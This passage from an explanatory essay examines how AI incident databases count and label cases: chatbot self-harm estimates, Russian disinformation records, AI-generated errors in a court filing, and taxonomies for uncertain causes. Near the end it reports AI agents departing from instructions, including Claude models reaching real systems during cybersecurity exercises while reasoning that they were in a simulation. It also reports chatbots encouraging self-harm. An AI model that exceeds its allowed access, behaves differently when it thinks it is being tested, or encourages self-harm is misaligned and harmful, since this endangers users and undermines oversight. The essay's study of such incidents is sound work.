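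The other proposal in the 2024 paper is to build specialised databases. Paeth and colleagues cite the Political Deepfakes Incidents Database as an example, which covers only synthetic media about politics and public debate. Specialists can collect details that a general archive has no field for, as NHTSA did when it measured how long each hazard had been visible. But their knowledge cannot replace missing data, and NHTSA had too little to assess 131 of the 956 crashes even though it could demand information from Tesla.

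### Chatbots and self-harm in two databases

Grouped records can distort totals much more than the Tesla cases suggest. Mengesha and colleagues, who include McGregor, argue that a raw incident count depends on how readily people report harm, how widely they use the system, and how often each use causes harm. As a test, they estimated the number of conversations in the United States in which a person sought support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm and a chatbot encouraged them or failed to discourage them. They used a language model to search the AIID for matching incidents and estimate how many harmful conversations each record represented. They then searched the OECD's monitor and made a separate estimate from usage data.

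| Measure | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Matching AIID records | 2 | 12 |
| Harmful conversations assessed from those records | 2 | 10,014 to 110,025 |
| Matching OECD entries | 8 | 77 |
| Individual cases left in the OECD data after cleaning | 1 | 3 |
| Estimated harmful conversations | 2.4 million | 4 million |
| Estimated conversations about suicide or self-harm | 4 million | 12 million |

Of the 12 AIID records for 2025, six are about individual people, three are about safety tests, and three combine many cases. Two of the combined records account for almost all of the increase in the harm count. One is based on OpenAI's statement about how many of its users show signs of suicidal thinking, and the other on a survey of harmful chatbot characters across several platforms. The number of individual cases rose from two to six, while the assessed harm count rose at least 5,000-fold.

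Mengesha and colleagues removed duplicates and composite accounts from the OECD's 77 entries, which left three individual cases. Many of the entries concerned a death or the lawsuit that followed it. Because of the monitor's four-day window, a death and a lawsuit months later can easily become separate entries. The number of raw entries increased almost tenfold between the two years, but the cleaned data contain too few cases to support any trend.

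For their separate estimate, Mengesha and colleagues started from OpenAI's figure that about 0.15 per cent of its weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. They applied this rate to estimated US use of all the main chatbots, then used OpenAI's test results to estimate how often the replies were undesirable. They estimated that exposure, the number of relevant conversations, roughly tripled, while harm rose by a factor of about 1.7.

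Harm per conversation therefore fell to about 1.7/3, or 0.57, of its earlier level. The paper inverts the fraction and gives "3/1.7 = 0.55" (3/1.7 is about 1.76), but its conclusion is still correct. The estimated totals imply that 60 per cent of the relevant conversations received a harmful reply in 2024 and 33 per cent in 2025, a fall of about 44 per cent.

This fall depends more on OpenAI's figures than the wide range of sources suggests. Mengesha and colleagues calculated harm by multiplying the number of conversations by OpenAI's rate of undesirable replies, so the improvement per conversation comes entirely from that rate. If other companies' chatbots improved more slowly, the estimate is too optimistic. "Harm" here means a bad reply, whether or not the person was injured. Their classifier gives a 59 per cent weight to their conclusion that use is growing while each use becomes safer,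 and 32 per cent to the possibility that the data cannot support a classification.

### Forecasting incident counts

Anyone forecasting the number of AIID records has to predict how journalists, contributors and editors will behave as well as how much harm AI will cause. Atherton made well over half of the submissions that Mengesha and colleagues counted, so a change in how much time he has could affect the total more than a change in any product's safety. Publicity also affects reporting. NHTSA noticed that complaints about phantom braking coincided with a recall, the opening of its own investigation and related media coverage.

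The answer to a forecasting question can depend heavily on its wording. "Incidents in 2025" could mean events that happened in 2025 or records that editors created that year. The count of events can keep rising for years as editors add old ones, and it can fall when they merge duplicates or correct dates. A good question would specify the date field, whether issues and variants count, and which copy of the database settles the answer. It would also cover what happens if the editors change their rules, since the 2026 guide treats many aggregate studies as issues.

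A forecast of harm also needs a measure of use. For cars, it might predict crashes per mile driven, but NHTSA warns that Tesla mostly learns of crashes that set off airbags or similar devices, and airbags deploy in only 18 per cent of police-reported crashes. Mengesha and colleagues could not classify the trends in cyberattacks or deepfake scams, partly because failed attacks go unreported. For chatbots and self-harm, the most useful quantity to forecast would be the share of relevant conversations that receive a harmful reply, measured the same way at several companies.

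## Influence campaigns, court filings and records with unnamed actors

No regulator can make the people behind a covert propaganda campaign hand over their data, as NHTSA could with Tesla's crash data. Paeth and colleagues use several Russian campaigns as examples of temporal ambiguity, because such campaigns run for years and keep changing. The sources for these records also often don't identify who built the AI system or who used it. The 2024 paper has no heading for this problem, but the 2026 guide has detailed rules for it.

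### Three records of Russian disinformation

The AI Incident Database's *Incident 585* concerns an alleged Russian plan to place propaganda in Latin American media. The U.S. Department of State's *The Kremlin's Efforts to Covertly Spread Disinformation in Latin America* (2023) describes the plan without mentioning AI. It names the operators as two Russian firms (the Social Design Agency and Structura), an organisation called the Institute for Internet Development, and four individuals. A team in Russia would write articles, and local editors, most likely in Chile, would rework them and publish them as local journalism.

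The claim about AI appears in The New York Times' *U.S. Tries New Tack on Russian Disinformation* (2023), which reported that the firms "intend to" use chatbots to amplify the articles on social media. The newspaper called the operation "nascent", and the official in charge of the disclosure declined to describe the new information behind it. ZNetwork's commentary *Provocations by the U.S. State Department Can Chill Press Freedom* objected that the department had offered no public evidence.

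The AIID describes the plan as an existing practice, in which the firms "rely on" local writers and chatbots amplify the stories. Readers will take "Allegedly" in the title to mean that the officials' claim may be false, but the officials made a different claim. Under the 2026 guide, a plan to use AI is at most an issue, so the editors should reclassify Incident 585 unless they find a source showing that the firms went ahead with the chatbots. The record also lists Oleg Yasinsky and Oleg Yasinskiy as two deployers, although the State Department gives these as alternative spellings of one journalist's name.

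The AI Incident Database's *Incident 602* is much broader, covering Russia's use of AI to weaken Western support for Ukraine. An editor's note calls it a "catch-all" for coverage that describes such activity only in general terms. The record lists the Russian government as both developer and deployer but doesn't identify the system it built. One of the incident's seven articles, "AI Helps Uncover Russian State-Sponsored Disinformation in Hungary", is about researchers who used AI to study propaganda, so it isn't evidence that AI caused the harm.

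The third record, the AI Incident Database's *Incident 755*, concerns a single video from July 2024, in which a man who claimed to work for a Bugatti dealership in Paris said that Olena Zelenska, the wife of Ukraine's president, had bought a car for €4.5 million. According to CNN's *Deepfake video targeting Zelensky's wife linked to Russian disinformation campaign* (2024), the video got about 18 million views on X within 24 hours. Bugatti said that the sale had never happened and that the invoice was forged, and the dealership's operator filed a criminal complaint.

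The sources establish the victim and the falsehood well, and they give good evidence that AI was used. CBS News' *Deepfake targets Ukraine's first lady Olena Zelenksa* concluded that AI had created the video, and a detection company told CNN it had "high certainty" of manipulation. But CBS could not establish who made the video, and neither outlet names the software. The link to Russia comes from a website that carried an early version of the video. The security company Recorded Future connected that website to a network it calls CopyCop. CNN called the Russian link "likely".

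This uncertainty can help the operators. In RUSI's *The AI videos supercharging Russia's online disinformation campaigns* (2026), the researcher Sophie Williams-Dunning says such campaigns offer "plausible deniability" that Russia's official media outlets lack.

### A campaign and one event within it

Editors can keep separate records for an influence campaign and an event within it, an approach that would also suit the Dutch scandal. Atherton and McGregor require the campaign to be a bounded operation. One article can support both records, and editors should link them as related incidents, but they should not create a record for every post or image.

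The Zelenska video easily qualifies for a separate record because it has its own date and victim. Its record refers readers to Incident 701, which has 36 reports and covers the wider network around John Mark Dougan, an American fugitive in Russia. The video would be hard to find among those reports if it didn't have its own record.

Two details of the video's record don't fit the current guide. The incident date is 3 July, but the guide dates a deepfake from its first distribution, and CBS traced an early version to 1 July. The record also lists the system as "Deepfake technology", a term Atherton and McGregor reserve for media that impersonate or deceptively depict a real person. CNN describes the salesman as non-existent, so "Synthetic video generation technology" would be safer unless a source shows that the makers altered footage of a real man.

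Incident 602 does not describe an operation with clear limits. The editors could keep it as an issue for general coverage and move articles about events with identifiable dates to separate records. They have already done this for a fake video of President Zelensky surrendering and for recordings that allegedly influenced an election in Slovakia.

### Facts that outsiders lack and facts that nobody has

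Paeth and colleagues distinguish facts that are *unavailable* to an editor, because someone else holds them, from facts that are *unattainable*, because nobody can now establish them. Whether a missing fact is unavailable or unattainable can depend on where the AI system ran.

According to the OECD's *OpenAI Blocks Russian ChatGPT Accounts Used for Disinformation Campaign* (2026), OpenAI identified and blocked ChatGPT accounts that had produced social media posts and manipulated academic content. Because ChatGPT runs on OpenAI's servers, the company could connect the accounts to the campaign. But the operators hid their locations with virtual private networks, so even OpenAI may not know exactly who they were.

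CopyCop is harder to trace. The OECD's *AI-Powered Russian Disinformation Network Expands with Hundreds of Fake News Sites* (2025) reports that the network used self-hosted, uncensored models based on Meta's Llama 3 to produce content for more than 300 sites. Somebody else altered Meta's model and ran it on other machines, so Meta would not normally have logs of what it wrote. The operators carelessly left some evidence, such as the instructions to an AI system that CNN found at the top of fake articles.

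| Missing fact | Who might know it | Could a reporting law supply it? |
|---|---|---|
| Which software produced the Zelenska video | Its makers, and the provider if they used an online service | Only if the provider can match the video to an account |
| How many people watched it | The platforms, roughly | Partly, because view counts can include automated accounts |
| What CopyCop told its own models to write | The network's operators | No, because they would not comply |
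| Whether the video reduced support for Ukraine | Probably nobody | No |

A reporting law works better when the deployer is an ordinary business, though missing or destroyed logs would still leave gaps. Lawmakers could prevent some of these gaps by requiring companies to keep adequate logs before anything goes wrong, but that would do little about a model that a user has downloaded and changed.

McGregor (2026) argues in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* that fear of lawsuits also gives companies a reason to keep quiet about what they know. A person who sues for damages has to show harm, and an honest internal account of an AI incident describes the harm and its causes. That person's lawyers may be able to obtain the account through legal discovery, in which each party must disclose relevant documents. McGregor points to a March 2026 jury decision that Meta and Google were liable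 in a trial over social media addiction, with about 2,000 other lawsuits awaiting the result. Instead of candid accounts, many companies collect what he calls "incident analogues", such as user complaints and bug reports, which avoid the language of harm.

McGregor bases this on years of advising companies and governments, and cites no survey of how often legal advice stops a disclosure. The explanation is still plausible, and it fits OpenAI's willingness to publicise the Russian accounts, where outsiders had misused its product. He recommends that companies have their lawyers turn incidents into engineering requirements without increasing liability. This could make products safer, but it would give the AIID's editors no more information. He suggests that governments start with AI security incidents, because officials already have ways to share security data and companies have less reason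 to object.

### Labelling a cause as known or potential

When the facts about a system are missing, an expert can often still make a reasonable guess. Pittaras and McGregor (2022), in *A taxonomic system for failure cause analysis of open source AI incidents*, designed the Goals, Methods, and Failures (GMF) taxonomy to record such guesses openly. Annotators work from what the system was for towards what went wrong:

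1. They label the system's goal, which the reports nearly always make clear.
2. They find earlier incidents with the same goal and note the methods recorded for them.
3. They combine this with expert knowledge of how engineers build such systems, and label the likely method.
4. They narrow the earlier incidents to those that share the method.
5. They use the failures recorded for those incidents, again with expert knowledge, to label the likely technical causes.

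For each label, the annotator attaches the relevant passages from the reports and marks the label "known", meaning nearly certain, or "potential", meaning more likely than average. The annotator also explains the choice in a comment so readers can challenge it.

Pittaras and McGregor's worked example is Incident 72, in which Facebook's software translated a Palestinian man's "good morning" as "attack them" and Israeli police arrested him. The annotator takes the system's goal, "Translation", directly from the reports. With that label, the annotator can retrieve other translation failures, such as the gender bias in Google Translate, and ask specialists how these systems usually work and fail. If the reports don't describe the software, the annotator might label "Transformer Neural Network" a potential method. The annotator might also label "Distributional Bias" a potential cause, reasoning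 that the training data contained too little of the man's dialect. If Facebook later published a technical account, an editor could change either label to "known" or remove it.

In the first 41 incidents, annotators marked 49 per cent of labels as known and 51 per cent as potential. They gave each incident an average of 1.2 goals, 2.4 methods and 3.8 failure causes. Assuming every goal label was known, only about 39 per cent of the method and cause labels were. Anyone counting technical causes in the AIID should therefore report known and potential causes separately.

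Using earlier incidents can also spread errors. If one annotator guesses wrongly about a translation system, the next may treat that guess as evidence about a similar system, and after a few repetitions a weak idea can look like a pattern. Annotators could reduce this risk by relying only on earlier labels marked "known", but they would then have fewer cases to learn from.

Paeth and colleagues also note that a developer may replace the model or add safeguards during a long incident, so a cause that was correct in the first year may be wrong in the third. CopyCop, for example, could switch models at any time without telling anyone. They add that the taxonomy covers only technical failures, and deliberate misuse may not involve one. Whoever made the Zelenska video presumably got what they wanted from the software. In such a case, an annotator should leave the failure cause blank, because the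 lack of a filter against propaganda is a choice about what the product allows, not a malfunction.

### Wording, names and notes in the 2026 guide

In 2024 the AIID relied on taxonomies such as GMF to record uncertainty explicitly. Under the 2026 guide, editors do much of this as part of ordinary editing. For example, they enter names in fields called "alleged developer" and "alleged deployer", so a name in either field is an allegation rather than a finding.

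The wording of a title depends on the evidence. If a company admits an event but disputes its responsibility, the editor states the event directly and words the claim of responsibility cautiously. If a case settles without an admission, the editor still describes the wrongdoing as alleged. When people dispute whether a video is AI-generated, the editor attributes the judgement, as in "Video Reportedly Identified as AI-Generated".

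Atherton and McGregor also want editors to stop using "Unknown" as a name. It groups unrelated incidents under one entity, which can look like a single very active company in a count by developer. Editors should enter a class that the source supports, such as "scammers", and leave the field without a named entity if even the role is uncertain. They must not infer the developer from a product's popularity or the style of its output, or call an operation state-controlled merely because of its language, themes or account locations.

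The Zelenska record has changed in this direction. An older copy in the AI Incident Database listed "Unknown deepfake creators" as the developer and "Unknown deepfake app" as the system. The later version lists general classes of developer instead, and its title now includes "Purported" before "Deepfake" and "Alleged" before "Russian Disinformation Campaign". "Alleged" is justified, because the Russian link is only likely. "Purported" is too cautious, because two outlets reported good evidence that AI was used and neither mentioned anyone disputing it. The deployer field now contains several overlapping classes, including "Pro-Kremlin actors" and "Pro-Russian information manipulation actors", which add little to what the sources establish. Incident 585 still listed its developer as "Unknown" in a 2026 copy.

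The guide offers a sample note for doubts that don't fit in a title. It begins "AI involvement is attributed to [source]" and adds that nobody has publicly identified the model or developer. If later reporting undermines the AI claim, for example by showing that a forensic report was forged, the editor must revise the record and may have to reclassify it or remove it from the incident collection. Atherton and McGregor also warn that a detection tool's output may not be enough to justify stating as fact that something is AI-generated.

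These rules should make individual records fairer, but they help less with searching the whole database. Notes are optional free text, and "allegedly" can express doubt about whether the event happened, whether AI was involved or who was responsible, so a researcher who wants only incidents with well-supported AI involvement still has to read the records one by one.

### AI-generated errors in a court filing

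The operator of an influence campaign is usually hidden, but a court filing carries the name of whoever submitted it. The guide's main example is an emergency motion that the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell filed in Prince Global Holdings' case in the federal bankruptcy court for the Southern District of New York. According to the record's title, the motion "Contained AI-Generated Legal Errors".

An invented citation becomes an incident when it enters a consequential legal process, such as when a lawyer files it with a court. If a colleague catches it in a private draft, it is normally only a product error or an issue. The incident date is therefore the day of filing, even if newspapers learn of the mistake weeks later.

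An editor following the guide would complete the record roughly as follows.

| Field | Entry | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Deployer | Sullivan & Cromwell LLP; Law firms | The specific name identifies the event, and the class lets readers compare it with others |
| Developer | No named company | An undisclosed tool gives no basis for naming one |
| System | Generative AI systems; AI-assisted legal drafting systems | The product is unidentified, but its function is clear |
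| Harmed parties | The bankruptcy court; Courts; the parties in the case; Parties to legal proceedings | The errors burdened people who had to deal with the filing |

Editors are most likely to make mistakes in the developer field. Atherton and McGregor warn against inferring from a law firm's clients that the developer is OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. They also warn against treating "Joint Provisional Liquidators" as an organisation just because a filing capitalises the term, which describes the role of people appointed by a court.

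The title omits "allegedly", which the guide's rules allow only if the firm admitted the AI errors or a court found them. Readers can't tell from the title which product failed or whether a particular lawyer acted dishonestly.

The wording would need to change if a lawyer denied using AI. Suppose a judge finds that three cases cited in a brief do not exist, and the lawyer says a human assistant copied them from an old memo. The false citations don't establish that AI was involved, since people can also invent or garble citations. If a credible source attributes the errors to AI, the editor could write "Reportedly" and record the denial in a note. If the only evidence is that the citations look like a chatbot's work, the case should stay out of the incident collection.

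### Separate ratings and required fields

*Deviant Machines* (Lemieux and Abouzeid, 2026) records uncertainty in a form that researchers can sort. It examines 18 incidents in which AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with software tools, departed from rules or instructions. Lemieux and Abouzeid gave one rating for their confidence that an agent had performed the actions and another for their confidence in the explanation of why. The second rating could be high only if there was a controlled comparison or independent corroboration.

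The editors group the incidents into 16 rows. Confidence in who acted is high in 13 of them, but confidence in why is high in only one, an economic experiment on price collusion. This difference mattered when Anthropic's Claude models reached real computer systems during cybersecurity exercises. In July, Anthropic attributed the events mainly to the test set-up and operations, partly because the models had written in their reasoning that they were in a simulation. By September, it had decided that this reasoning was biased towards concluding that they were in a simulation. Anthropic's explanation changed, but nobody had reason to doubt that the models had acted.

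Lemieux and Abouzeid exclude misuse directed by humans, so the AIID would need to adapt their method. The database could give separate ratings for whether AI was involved, who used it and how it contributed to the harm. Incident 585 would then score higher for its operators than for its use of AI, and the opposite would be true of Incident 755. Both records currently use much the same cautious wording.

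*The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) instead has required fields for how an agent failed, including how independently it acted, what started the event and what happened to any safeguard. Each of the registry's 487 records must include a quotation from a source, and annotators mark a fact as missing if the source does not establish it. Marking facts as missing is compatible with the AIID's rule against "Unknown", because a missing value in a field doesn't create a fictitious actor.

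A separate flag marks 113 records where the agent's role is debatable. Among records in which an agent acted, 33 per cent involved actual harm, or 32 per cent without the flagged cases. Reassigning every debatable case to make the share as low or as high as possible gives a range of 27 to 42 per cent. The AIID's free-text notes don't allow a calculation like this. However, the labels need an independent check, because the second reviewer could see the first reviewer's decisions and the authors' employer sells security products for AI agents.

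The sources for 390 of the 487 records don't include information on whether a safeguard worked, and the access that the agent's tools had is unknown for all 487. Making a field required cannot supply the missing facts, but regulators could use the list of gaps to decide what companies should have to report.
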